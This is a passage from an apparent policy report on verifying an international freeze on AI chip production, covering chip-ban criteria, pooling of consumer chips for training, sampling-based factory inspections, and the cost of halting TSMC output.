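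The replacement chips would need more silicon to deliver the same computing performance. A wafer of H100s has a combined TPP of about 950,000 before defects, a wafer of dies like the LP30 would have about 580,000, and Cerebras's wafer-sized WSE-3 has 250,000. If AI companies used a tenth of leading-edge wafers in 2025, matching that year's performance with WSE-3s would take around 40% of them. AI companies could get some of those wafers by outbidding makers of phones and PCs, so a freeze meant to spare ordinary chips could make those chips scarcer. Patel, Xie and Nishball report that TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity was already limiting accelerator production in March 2026, while Samsung's 4-nanometre lines had spare capacity.

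On-chip memory cells have nearly stopped shrinking, which would slow improvement in these designs. Cerebras's on-chip memory grew from 18 gigabytes to 40 and then only to 44 over three generations, and its next system will use the same wafer. The way to add more is to stack memory on top of the chip. The LP40, Groq's planned successor to the LP30, would have DRAM bonded directly to it and use a version of CoWoS. Packaging controls could stop that chip if they covered every method of joining logic to stacked memory, whatever it is called.

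Memory makers are also developing high-bandwidth flash, which stacks the kind of memory used for storage, so a ban that mentioned only DRAM would not cover it. By Ma and Patterson's figures, one stack would hold 512 gigabytes and read as fast as HBM4, but repeated writing wears it out. It therefore suits running a finished model, whose weights do not change, better than training, which rewrites them at every step. *Exploring High-Bandwidth Flash for Modern LLM Inference* (Son, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that it could serve as a GPU's main memory for running models if its read speed matched HBM's and its endurance improved greatly.

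### Errors at the package and at the wafer

The table compares a ban on HBM, a ban on all advanced packaging, and the 30-billion-transistor limit from the US foundry rule.

| Chip | HBM ban | Ban on all advanced packaging | 30-billion limit at the wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200, AI | stopped | stopped | stopped |
| Nvidia H20, AI | stopped | stopped | stopped |
| Nvidia Groq LP30, AI | passes | passes | stopped |
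| Cerebras WSE-3, AI | passes | depends on wording | stopped |
| Nvidia L40S, AI | passes | passes | stopped |
| Fujitsu A64FX, science | stopped | stopped | passes on an exact count |
| Intel Xeon 8592+, server | passes | stopped | stopped |
| Intel Core Ultra 9 288V, laptop | passes | stopped | stopped until 2027 |
| Apple A18 Pro, phone | passes | stopped if InFO counts | passes |

A ban on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) misses three of the five accelerators. It does catch the H20, which the export limits on performance miss, and the only chip it wrongly stops is the scientific processor. The transistor limit catches all five accelerators but also stops the server and laptop chips. A broad packaging ban does worse than either.

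Governments could use the HBM ban and the wafer limit together. Halting HBM would stop most current accelerator production, and they could do it immediately because nobody has to read a chip design to recognise an HBM stack. Reviewers at the foundry would then concentrate on large dies that do not use HBM. Some of these are easy to identify. A customer who wants wafers left uncut, with wiring across the gaps where a saw would normally cut, is building something like the WSE-3. The LP30 also stands out because it has 500 megabytes of memory on one die, while the Xeon 8592+ has 320 megabytes of shared cache across two dies.

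Accelerators that use graphics memory are harder to stop selectively. The RTX PRO 6000 and the L40S each share a die and a type of memory with a gaming card, so a ban at either the memory maker or the foundry would stop the gaming card too.

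## Could chips that stay legal be pooled for AI work?

A buyer who can no longer get accelerators could try to pool gaming cards, phones or servers, which a selective freeze would leave on sale. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether such chips could be used to breach an agreement. The answer depends largely on the job, because training a frontier model makes heavy demands on memory and the links between chips, while a small trained model can run on a single gaming card.

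### One H100 in ordinary chips

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 and the neural engine in Apple's A18 Pro phone processor has about 280, so on paper 57 phones match the H100 in arithmetic. The table gives the same ratio for memory and link speed, and adds a gaming card and a server processor. Link speeds count both directions. They are 900 gigabytes a second for the H100's connections to other GPUs, 2.5 for the phone's USB port, 128 for the gaming card's slot and 640 for all the server processor's expansion lanes combined.

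| To match one H100 | A18 Pro phones | RTX 5090 gaming cards | Xeon 8592+ server processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (TPP) | 57 | 2.4 | 8 |
| Memory bandwidth | 56 | 1.9 | 9 |
| Link speed | 360 | 7 | 1.4 |
| Price of the arithmetic match | $57,000 | $5,900 | $92,000 |
| Power of the arithmetic match | about 300 watts | 1,360 watts | 2,800 watts |

The prices are based on a phone's launch price of $999, Intel's list price of $11,600 for the server processor, and Epoch AI's upper figure of $2,500 for the gaming card. The power figure for the phones is based on an assumed 5 watts each. Epoch AI puts an H100 at about $25,000 and 700 watts.

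Only the gaming card, the RTX 5090, is cheaper than the H100, and TPP overstates its speed in training. According to *Puro-2B* (2026), which describes a model trained on these cards, Nvidia halves the speed of the card's matrix units when they keep the running total in 32 bits, as training commonly requires. The card then performs about 210 trillion 16-bit operations a second, compared with 989 trillion for the H100. Matching one H100 in training therefore takes 4.7 cards, which draw 2,700 watts and cost about $12,000. That is still less than half the H100's price, but it excludes the computers that hold the cards and the network that joins them.

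Under the 4,800 TPP limit, only the slower RTX 5090 D would stay legal, and matching an H100's rated performance would take 3.3 of them.

Matching the H100's memory bandwidth takes almost the same number of phones as matching its arithmetic, but each phone can quickly read only its own 8 gigabytes. A 70-gigabyte model would have to be spread over at least nine phones, which would exchange results through their USB ports at every layer. The server processors have plenty of memory and good links, but they are expensive for the amount of arithmetic they can do.

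### Training across slow links

In ordinary training on many chips, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works on different text. After every step, the groups average their corrections to the weights. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what this would mean over home internet connections, which typically upload 60 million bits a second. For a model with 671 billion weights:

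2 × 671 billion weights × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits a second = about 716,000 seconds

The factor of 2 accounts for both sending the corrections and receiving the average. One update would take eight days, so a training run of 235,000 updates would take more than 5,000 years.

In 2023, Google researchers published DiLoCo, a way around this. Each group takes up to 500 training steps on its own before it shares the total change in its weights, which cuts the traffic up to 500-fold. Compressing these changes cuts it further. But the groups' weights diverge between exchanges, so some of their work is wasted. In the research that Epoch AI reviews, going from one group to eight reduced quality as much as losing a third of the computing power would. If every eightfold increase in the number of groups multiplied the computing needed by 1.5, 10,000 groups would need about six times as much computing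 as a single data centre for the same result. Nobody has tested the method at that scale.

*DiLoCoX* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports training a model with 107 billion weights over a 1-gigabit-per-second network, with negligible loss of quality. Training ran 357 times faster than with the ordinary method on the same network. The ordinary method barely works on such a slow network, so this figure does not show how close DiLoCoX comes to the speed of a data centre with fast links.

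*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a later, larger test over the public internet, in which participants who needed no approval to join trained a model with 72 billion weights. The model's test scores were broadly competitive with those of similarly sized models trained in data centres. The comparison included Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, and did not control for differences in training data. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), which describes the compression method, reports that the run was about seven times the scale of the previous record and used 1 trillion tokens of training text.

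This run didn't use a data centre's links, but it probably used data-centre chips, because this method requires every participant to hold a full copy of the model. At 16 bits, 72 billion weights take up 144 gigabytes, the memory of four and a half RTX 5090s, and training needs several times more for its working data. Other methods split the model between participants so smaller machines can join. The largest such run that Epoch AI lists produced a model with 8 billion weights.

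Pooling more devices also makes failures more frequent. If each device failed once a year, a pool of 5.7 million phones, which on paper equals 100,000 H100s, would lose one every five or six seconds. In the usual form of training, one failure can halt everything. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, describes a method that splits the chips into independent groups, so that the others can continue when one group fails. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips, a single group that could drop failed hardware and continue did useful work 40% of the time, compared with 80% for eight independent groups and 86% for sixteen. The real experiments ran on thousands of chips, with failures simulated to match the larger number.

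The quality of models trained this way was also in some doubt. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) points out that most studies had compared how well the models predict text and neglected how they perform after fine-tuning. The Google team later reported that its version did not hinder further training, which answers part of the objection.

### What gaming cards have trained

Evidence on gaming cards comes from much smaller models. *Puro-2B* describes a model with about 2 billion weights, trained on a cluster of RTX 5090s within a budget of $5,090. At the quoted rental price of 31 cents an hour, that buys about 16,400 card-hours. The cards achieved about 73% of their theoretical speed, weighted for the mix of number formats. The developers chose them partly because they could not get Nvidia's newest data-centre chips, owing to policy and cost. A freeze would encourage the same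 kind of substitution. The developers say the high utilisation depended on the model being small.

Limited memory slows training without preventing it. *MegaTrain* (2026) reports training a model with 14 billion weights on one RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020 with 24 gigabytes, at 30 trillion operations a second. By a common rule of thumb, such a model should see about 20 tokens per weight, and each token takes six operations per weight:

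6 × 14 billion weights × 280 billion tokens ÷ 30 trillion operations a second = about 780 million seconds

One card would therefore need 25 years to train the model from scratch.

When several cards work together, the slot that connects each one to the computer limits their speed. *LLMQ* (2025) compares the RTX 4090 with the cheaper RTX 5060 Ti, which has about a third of its arithmetic speed but an equally fast slot. The 5060 Ti generally achieved a slightly higher share of its peak speed because it spent less time waiting for data. If a regulator cut only the arithmetic speed of gaming cards, their usefulness for training would therefore fall by somewhat less than their arithmetic speed. Slowing the slot would hamper training more and barely affect most games.

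### How far pooled chips are from the frontier

Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs conducted over the internet up to the end of 2025 used about a thousandth as much computing as the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. The computing used in these internet runs had been growing 20-fold a year, while that used in frontier training had been growing fivefold. If both rates continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that volunteers and small companies can collect enough hardware this decade.

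The largest precedent for pooling ordinary computers is Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins. At its peak it performed 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined. Over 100 days, a pool that size could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, on the scale of GPT-4's training. That is about a thirtieth of Epoch AI's figure for the largest models of 2025. If the computing needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, an estimate Scher and colleagues cite, then after about three years such a pool could train a model equivalent to those in a 100-day run. The sixfold loss from using 10,000 groups would lengthen the wait to nearly five years.

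*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link several data centres from communities that train over the internet. A freeze would give companies and governments a reason to try a third arrangement, filling a single building with gaming cards, which may be a bigger concern than volunteers. The links between the cards would be a seventh as fast as the H100's but thousands of times faster than a home connection.

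At the efficiency *Puro-2B* reports, and counting only 16-bit speed, about 16,000 RTX 5090s could do as much arithmetic as Folding@home at its peak. The cards would cost around $40 million. The real number of cards, and so the cost, would be higher, perhaps much higher, because a model the size of GPT-4 does not fit on one card and the cards would spend more time exchanging data. Still, cost alone would not stop a determined state or a large company. The MIRI draft treaty is meant to close this route by setting its limit on the whole cluster, at 16 H100s, which equals about 38 RTX 5090s by TPP.

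### Fine-tuning and running finished models

Fine-tuning adjusts an existing model, which takes far less computing than training one from scratch. LoRA, a popular method, leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small set of new weights as a correction. Each training step updates only the new weights. For a layer with a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of weights (16.8 million), LoRA at rank 32 adds a 4,096 by 32 grid and a 32 by 4,096 grid, which together have 262,144 weights, or 1.6% as many.

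*Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* (2026) reports using LoRA on a model with 235 billion weights in a single server with eight RTX 4090s. At 16 bits the model takes up 470 gigabytes and the cards hold 192 in total, so much of it has to be kept in the server's ordinary memory. The eight cards have a lower combined TPP than three H100s. A selective freeze could not realistically prevent this kind of work, and neither could a full halt, because people already own so many of these cards.

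Ordinary chips are even better at running finished models, because chips serving separate users don't need a fast link between them. Two cards that each hold a copy of the model can serve twice as many people as one card. Joining cards to speed up a single copy works less well. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) found that adding a second card made it only 1.14 to 1.57 times as fast, and that the main benefit was room for longer texts.

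However, the model has to fit in the device's memory. A phone that reads 60 gigabytes a second could generate at most 40 tokens a second from a 1.5-gigabyte model, which has 3 billion weights at 4 bits each. An H100 could run the 70-gigabyte model at up to 48 tokens a second. The Xeon could run it at about five, and the phone could not hold it.

A good gaming card can already run capable models. Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on one RTX 5090 matched the best scores from 6 to 12 months earlier, though the practical lag may be longer because developers often tune small models for particular tests. For models of any size, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the gap between freely downloadable models and the best closed ones at four months. People could keep using every model they had already downloaded after a freeze on chips.

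Pooled chips could also generate the practice attempts that developers use to improve a model. In INTELLECT-2, a project that Epoch AI describes, more than 800 machines worked over the internet to improve a model with 32 billion weights. Generating attempts took four times as much computing as updating the weights. Loosely connected chips could generate the attempts, as long as each machine could hold the model.

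### What ordinary production adds each year

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and that the total had tripled during the year. About 13 million H100 equivalents were therefore sold in 2025. Quarterly sales have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, sales in 2026 would be roughly 33 million H100 equivalents. These counts leave out gaming GPUs and chips for self-driving cars.

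No comparable count exists for ordinary chips. Deloitte, a consultancy, says only that companies sold hundreds of millions of phones and PCs with AI circuits in 2025. To show the scale, the table assumes round numbers for both sales and average TPPs.

| Product | Assumed yearly sales | Assumed average TPP | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones and PCs with AI circuits | 500 million | 280 | 8.9 million |
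| Gaming cards | 40 million | 1,500 | 3.8 million |
| Server processors | 20 million | 1,000 | 1.3 million |

The total of 14 million roughly equals the accelerator output of 2025, so a selective freeze would have left about half of that year's new arithmetic capacity in production. But nearly two-thirds of that half would be spread across hundreds of millions of phones and PCs whose owners want them for other things, and most server processors would be busy running databases and websites.

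Of the chips that stay legal, gaming cards are the ones someone could realistically divert. A tenth of a year's production would equal 380,000 H100s on paper, or about half that for training if the whole range runs at half speed when adding up results in 32-bit precision. That is only 1% to 3% of the accelerators added in 2025, so the freeze would still have removed nearly all the growth in AI computing. But a single buyer who collected the diverted cards could build a cluster roughly comparable to the largest data centres at the end of 2025, which held around 300,000 H100 equivalents, though with worse links between chips and a much higher electricity bill.

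Production of ordinary chips would not stay constant either. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, and 1% of that would buy four million RTX 5090s at $2,500 each, if Nvidia could make so many. A freeze would also free up wafers now used for accelerators. A wafer holds about 89 dies the size of the RTX 4090's. At a TPP of 4,700 each, just under the limit, these dies would together have 44% of the computing capacity of a wafer of H100s. If foundries moved all their accelerator wafers to such cards, the freeze would cut new computing capacity by only about half. To prevent this, the freeze would have to cap the number of gaming dies as well as the performance of each one.

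### More AI hardware in ordinary chips

Designers are already adding AI circuits to phones, laptops and desktop computers for commercial reasons. Apple's M3 Ultra, a desktop processor from 2025, comes with up to 512 gigabytes of memory and reads it at 819 gigabytes a second. It could run the 70-gigabyte model at nearly 12 tokens a second, a quarter of the H100's maximum. A freeze would strengthen the incentive, because customers unable to rent accelerators would pay more for an ordinary computer that could do some of the same work.

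The extra circuits need little space. If Apple added 20 square millimetres of silicon with the H100's TPP per square millimetre to the A18 Pro, the phone's TPP would rise from 280 to about 670, and matching an H100's TPP would take 24 phones instead of 57.

Supporters of a selective freeze can answer that limits on density or total arithmetic would catch such chips, which is largely right for server processors. The export limits would hold the Xeon 8592+ to a TPP of about 2,450, less than a quarter above its score at base speed. It is less true of desktop chips, which fall under the exemption for products not meant for data centres, so a freeze would have to narrow that exemption.

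Any per-chip limit loose enough to allow today's laptops would also allow phones. If 500 million phones and PCs a year had a TPP of 670, together they would add the equivalent of 21 million H100s, more than all the accelerators sold in 2025, yet each would stay below half the 1,600 threshold. But more multipliers alone would not make them useful for large-scale training. Doubling a phone's multipliers without changing its memory would leave the new ones mostly idle when generating text, and the phone's USB port would be no faster. Phones worth pooling would also need more memory bandwidth and fast links, which cost money, shorten battery life and have little use in a phone. A reviewer could question fast links in a phone design more easily than a larger neural engine, which has an innocent explanation.

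## Could inspectors check a factory whose government might cheat?

The US foundry rules depend on TSMC wanting to obey them. Under an international freeze, the factory might belong to a company or state that others suspect of cheating. SMIC, which makes Huawei's accelerators, is partly state-owned, and American officials would not accept its word that it had stopped making them. Chinese officials would be just as wary of Intel, which designs server processors and makes many of them in its own factories. Samsung designs and manufactures chips, makes HBM and packages the two together, so it could finish an accelerator without any outside company seeing the work.

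In these cases the designer's data sheet and the packaging company's certificate prove little, since one company or government may control everyone who signs them. Inspectors would need the right to enter the factory and check for themselves. The MIRI draft treaty is weak on this point because its executive council, at first just the United States and China, approves inspections of suspicious sites by consensus. Read literally, this rule would let either country block an inspection of its own factories. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives members no right to refuse a short-notice inspection, although *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that no member has ever requested one.

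### Following a wafer through the factory

Inspectors would probably start with the masks, because one set can print thousands of wafers. Mask makers already scan finished masks for defects by comparing them with the file they came from. An inspector could watch the scan, confirm that the file belongs to a registered design, and seal the mask in a numbered box. Mask makers adjust the registered shapes before printing, so the inspector would also have to watch the software make those changes. Lithography machines record which masks they load, which gives a second record to compare with the register. But a factory intent on cheating could have other masks and false logs, so inspectors also need to account for the wafers:

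blank wafers bought − finished − scrapped − still in production = missing

110,000 − 100,000 − 4,000 − 5,000 = 1,000

The purchase figure should come from the supplier, not the factory. Scrap needs particular care because a factory could report good wafers as broken.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests comparing a factory's declared output with its floor area and number of lithography machines. If the machines can make 10 million exposures a year and each wafer needs 80, the factory can finish at most 125,000 wafers. This comparison would expose a factory that declared half its output, but one that declared 120,000 wafers could still hide 5,000. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) proposes tighter checks. Inspectors would put counters on the machines or their power supplies, compare the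 building with its plans to find hidden rooms, and search for undeclared machines.

Smuggled chips would be harder to catch at the factory exits than missiles were. Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles large enough to carry one. A thousand wafers fit in 40 standard carriers, which would fit in a van. Cut into 60,000 dies the size of the H100's, they would take up about 38 litres, the volume of a cabin bag, and weigh nearly 90 kilograms. Inspectors would therefore have to seal the carriers inside the factory and follow them to the packaging plant. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a chain of custody in which the last recorded holder is responsible for anything that goes missing.

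The packaging plant offers a separate check. Each H100 has five working HBM stacks, so 60,000 H100s need 300,000 stacks, which should leave a gap in a memory maker's accounts. This check helps less if the memory maker is in the same country as the factory, and it doesn't work for chips that use no HBM, such as Groq's.

Between visits, cameras could watch the mask store, the wafer store and the exits. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a system from nuclear inspections that combines cameras with laser scanners to detect movement across an invisible boundary. The paper suggests it for data centres, but it would also suit a mask store, which few people have reason to enter. An intruder would have to defeat the cameras and the lasers at the same time. Ansari argues that such equipment need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence. The treaty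 would then have to specify the consequence of a broken seal, such as a halt to production until inspectors have recounted everything.

Staff could also reveal cheating. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview them, and Scher suggests that an official from the employee's own country could oversee the interviews to prevent misconduct. The official's presence would be reasonable under an honest government but would silence employees if the government were cheating. Baker and colleagues propose regular in-person meetings between staff and inspectors, so that an employer can't easily stop someone from reporting a violation, and Scher mentions asylum for informants and their families. Most of the thousands of people who work in a large factory don't know what the chips are for, so inspectors should interview the engineers who prepare masks, test chips and plan packages.

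### How many wafers to test

Inspectors cannot open every chip, so they would test a random sample of wafers. Suppose a factory makes 100,000 wafers and 1,000 of them, or 1%, carry a forbidden accelerator. Each wafer drawn at random has a 99% chance of being permitted, so the chance that 300 are all permitted is 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 5%. The inspectors therefore have about a 95% chance of finding at least one forbidden wafer. The number of tests needed hardly depends on how many wafers the factory makes, so 300 tests would give about the same chance with a million wafers if 1% were forbidden.

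If half of the 60,000 H100-sized dies on those 1,000 wafers were defective, 30,000 would remain, more than the number of older chips OpenAI reportedly used to train GPT-4. The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a total that 16 H100s would reach in about two years and 30,000 would reach in around nine hours.

A more patient factory would hide a smaller share:

| Forbidden wafers in 100,000 | H100-sized dies, before defects | Chance that 300 tests find one | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
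|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60,000 | 95% | 300 |
| 100 | 6,000 | 26% | 3,000 |
| 10 | 600 | 3% | 26,000 |
| 1 | 60 | 0.3% | 95,000 |

Random tests are good at catching industrial-scale production but nearly useless against a small batch. A small batch still matters, because even the single wafer in the last row has nearly four times as many dies as the draft treaty allows in an unmonitored cluster.

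Repeating the tests helps, but the factory keeps producing in the meantime. If inspectors test 300 of every 100,000 wafers, or one in 333, a factory that slips in a few forbidden wafers at a time will make an average of 333 forbidden wafers before inspectors test one, no matter how slowly it adds them. Those wafers would hold about 20,000 H100-sized dies. To bring the average down to ten wafers, inspectors would have to test one wafer in ten.

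These odds assume that the inspectors choose the wafers. If the factory can keep nine-tenths of its forbidden wafers out of the pool, their share of the pool falls from 1% to about 0.1%, and the chance that 300 tests will find one falls from 95% to 26%. Testing whole carriers of wafers is convenient, but it can reduce the odds as much as cheating does. Wafers usually travel in carriers of 25 that all get the same masks, so an inspector who tests every wafer in 12 carriers does 300 tests but checks only 12 batches. If 1% of the carriers are forbidden, the chance of finding one is 11%. Testing one wafer from each of 300 carriers raises it back to about 95%.

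Testing one wafer from every carrier would be better still. It would catch even a single carrier of forbidden wafers, unless the factory mixed products within carriers. But 100,000 wafers would require 4,000 tests, so inspectors could do this only with a quick test.

The test will also make mistakes. If it recognises a forbidden chip 80% of the time, the 95% in the first row falls to 91%, which is tolerable. False alarms may do more harm. A test that wrongly flags 1% of innocent chips would produce about three false accusations in every round of 300, and the accused government would soon stop taking them seriously. Any alarm would need a second, more careful examination before anyone made it public.

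A wafer takes about three months to process, so a forbidden batch would be on the premises during several unannounced monthly visits. According to Baker, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can carry out some inspections at two hours' notice under the stronger of its two types of agreement, where it once had to give 24. A factory could not finish a wafer in either time, but it might be able to move one. Wasil and colleagues suggest taking samples midway through production. The transistor layers are made first and already show the circuit's repeated blocks, so inspectors could stop a batch before any working chips existed.

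### What it takes to open a chip

To examine a finished chip, a laboratory dissolves or cuts away the package, then strips the silicon one layer at a time and photographs each layer. This destroys the die but costs the factory little, because each wafer holds dozens more. None of the verification proposals estimates the cost of this work, so the figures here are rough estimates based on stated assumptions.

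Photographing every layer of a chip in full is very slow. For a die the size of a phone processor's, 100 square millimetres, an image with pixels 5 nanometres wide has 4 trillion pixels. An electron microscope that records 10 million pixels a second would need 4.6 days for one layer and about 70 days for 15 layers. At $200 an hour, that would cost roughly $330,000. A die the size of the H100's would take over a year and a half and cost about $2.7 million. Inspectors could not do this for 300 samples from every 100,000 wafers.

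Inspectors who have a register of approved designs need much less imaging, because they can photograph a few small squares and compare each with the same spot in the registered layout. At the speed assumed above, a square a tenth of a millimetre wide takes 40 seconds per layer. A die with a completely different design would fail to match almost everywhere. If a factory had replaced a fifth of an approved design with multipliers, twenty randomly placed squares would all miss the change only about 1% of the time. A smaller change could escape detection, but it would also add less computing power.

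Some evidence suggests that such comparisons work. In 2023, researchers from Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy compared four finished chips with their design files, looking for 40 tiny changes that colleagues had made. They found 37 and missed three, all on the 28-nanometre chip, the newest of the four. Those changes were far smaller than an array of multipliers, but a 3-nanometre chip is several generations denser, and its layers are harder to strip evenly.

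Most of the time would go into preparing the sample. If a specialist needs two working days for each chip, one person could test about 110 a year. Roughly 3.8 million wafers were made at 3 and 5 nanometres in 2025. Testing 300 of every 100,000 would take about 100 specialists, and testing one from every carrier would take nearly 1,400. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year, but each check consists of reading the chip's serial number and activity log and looking for tampering.

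### How ready is factory inspection?

Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of inspecting and continuously monitoring chip factories as high, with less than a year of preparation. Ansari considers physical inspection deployable now, though labour-intensive. Barnett and colleagues are more cautious and rate it "medium".

The ratings probably differ largely because they cover different tasks. Scher and Thiergart have in mind inventory audits, cameras, interviews, and checks that a factory has the capacity it claims, all of which inspectors in other fields have done for decades. Deciding whether a chip is an accelerator is a different skill, and none of the ratings is based on a trial of it in a working factory. Ansari considers the most demanding level of assurance, which includes destructive tests of sampled chips, not yet feasible. It seems, then, that inspectors could begin counting and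 guarding wafers within months but would need longer to sort them reliably.

There are few enough factories to inspect often. In 2023, Shavit counted fewer than two dozen that could make chips at 14 nanometres or below. According to Baker, the IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020. That many inspections would allow about 120 visits a year to each factory, or one every three days. The United States already keeps resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant.

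Nuclear inspections also have a fairly good record, with one serious weakness. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest system for each type of nuclear treaty, but an earlier IAEA system, which focused on sites that governments had declared, repeatedly missed secret ones. Inspectors investigated sites in four countries that turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities, and in three of those countries they acted mainly on tips from intelligence agencies. The United States openly accused Russia of working on a banned missile about five years after the work began, and a factory could make a great many wafers in that time.

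The comparison also makes chip inspection look easier than it is. Instruments can identify enriched uranium whatever its owner says it is for, but permitted and forbidden chips are made of the same materials and differ only in their pattern. Baker's plan for chip factories is about counting and tracking AI chips, so it starts after those chips have been told apart from others, a step that a selective freeze would still have to carry out.

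### Trade secrets

Companies would have good reasons to resist these inspections. A factory's most valuable knowledge is how it sets its machines and how many of its dies work. SMIC makes 7-nanometre chips without EUV machines, and American inspectors who learned how could help its competitors or help Washington tighten export controls. A Chinese inspector at Intel or TSMC could learn things that US law forbids those companies to tell China. Inspections would also put customers' chip designs at risk. A government might refuse inspections for these reasons even if it wasn't cheating, so others couldn't tell from a refusal whether it was.

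The simplest remedy is to show inspectors less. They don't need to know the temperature of a furnace or the recipe for an etching gas, and host officials could accompany them throughout their visits, as they do with nuclear inspectors. Counting wafers reveals total output but not how many dies work. Counting good dies at the packaging plant does reveal how many work, so the accounts there could combine many products, or software could report only whether the totals balanced. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a small group of experts from each country examine the designs and sampled chips under strict information security.

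An isolated computer could again keep the chip designs secret, under stricter rules adapted from a method Baker and colleagues propose for checking AI models. The inspectors would supply the machines, and the factory's side would control the doors, the cables and whatever left the room. The computer would compare the registered layout with the microscope images and output only "match" or "no match". Each side would worry that a camera or counter might contain a hidden transmitter. Baker and colleagues suggest using equipment with simple, published designs that both sides have vetted, and having the host take apart a random sample of the devices.

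If the evidence behind a "no match" result is secret, other governments would have to decide whether to believe the accusation without seeing that evidence, and the accused state could say that the inspectors had made it up. Baker and colleagues list steps for handling ambiguous findings, from a request for clarification through a focused investigation to a temporary pause in operations. In a chip factory, the focused investigation might be a joint examination of another die from the same wafer, which the inspectors had sealed and kept for that purpose.

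Inspections can also be too intrusive. Shavit warns that, judging by the history of arms control, the strictest possible measures may make states less likely to comply. A treaty that required access to every recipe and design might never include SMIC.

### Confirming that a factory is shut

A full halt avoids most of these difficulties, because any freshly processed wafer in a closed factory is a violation, whatever it is for. That helps explain the "high" rating Barnett and colleagues give to verifying a shutdown.

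Much of the evidence is also visible from outside. Leading-edge factories run day and night and use large amounts of electricity, purified water and special gases. They give off heat that infrared satellites can detect, and thousands of people come to work at them. Together, these signs show quite well whether a factory is running, but not whether it is making phone processors or accelerators.

The signs are weaker for a factory kept ready to restart. Its fans and cooling systems have to stay on to protect the machines, and they can account for around half of a factory's electricity. If a site draws 100 megawatts in full production and 50 when idle, running it at 2% of capacity would add only about 1 megawatt, which an outside observer could easily miss. A closed leading-edge line may also share a site with an older line that is still working.

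Inspectors would therefore still have to go inside, but their work would be much simpler. They could remove an essential part from each lithography machine, store it elsewhere, and seal the machine. Later visits would mostly involve checking the seals. The IAEA has more than 23,000 seals in place at nuclear sites. Under the MIRI draft, monitoring of a factory ends once inspectors have satisfactorily overseen its decommissioning, but a factory that is only sealed would need visits for as long as the freeze lasted.

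Neither kind of freeze can rely only on visits to declared factories. Koopmanschap and Barten think it is currently infeasible to build a secret factory for frontier AI chips, because such plants are too large and complex. They expect secret factories to become easier to build as the computing power needed for a violation falls, but think hidden data centres would become a problem first. Baker suggests looking for secret factories using satellites and equipment suppliers' sales records. Those records are most useful while a few foreign companies make the machines, and China is working to replace those machines with its own.

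## What would a selective freeze cost, and what would a full halt cost?

Inspectors can verify that a chip factory is closed more easily than they can sort the chips a working one makes, but closing it also stops production of every ordinary chip made there. There seems to be no published estimate of the cost of either a selective freeze or a full halt. Company accounts give a starting point, but estimating the wider damage from them takes some rough assumptions.

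### AI's share of chip production

TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $46.7 billion, or $187 billion a year at that rate. On its October earnings call, TSMC said that 79% of its wafer revenue came from 7-nanometre and smaller chips: 8% from 2-nanometre, 33% from 3-nanometre, 28% from 5-nanometre and 10% from 7-nanometre. High-performance computing brought in 68% of total revenue and smartphones 21%, while cars and small connected devices, such as watches and speakers, brought in 4% each.

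Neither split isolates AI. The computing category also includes desktop and laptop processors, as TweakTown's *TSMC posts $33.1 billion for the quarter, its best quarter in history* points out. The node categories also mix AI chips with other chips. According to heise's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble*, TSMC counts its 4-nanometre processes, which it uses for Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, as part of the 5-nanometre generation.

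The last figure TSMC gave for AI alone is vague. In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the company put accelerators at a "high-teens percent" of its 2025 revenue of $122 billion. At 18%, that is $22 billion. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) implies total revenue of about $176 billion for 2026. Three ways of updating the AI share give quite different answers:

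- If accelerator revenue grew 57%, in line with TSMC's January forecast for the years to 2029, it would reach $35 billion, or 20% of the total.
- If it grew 110%, as Nvidia's data-centre revenue did over the past year, it would reach $46 billion, or 26%.
- If all growth in the computing category since 2025 came from accelerators, they would now bring in $78 billion a year, or 42% of revenue at the current rate.

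The first is probably too low. In July, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, declined to update the forecast but said growth was stronger than before. In October he said the forecast might be conservative, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Projects 58% Fourth-Quarter Revenue Growth as Expansion Weighs on Margins* (2026). The third is too high, because server processors and networking chips are growing as well. The estimates that follow use 25%.

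TSMC's rivals at the leading edge are much smaller. TrendForce's quarterly estimates put Samsung's foundry sales at roughly $13 billion in 2025. Intel's factories took in $17.8 billion that year, nearly all of it from Intel's own product divisions. Samsung, Intel and SMIC don't publish their revenue by node, and the estimates leave SMIC out.

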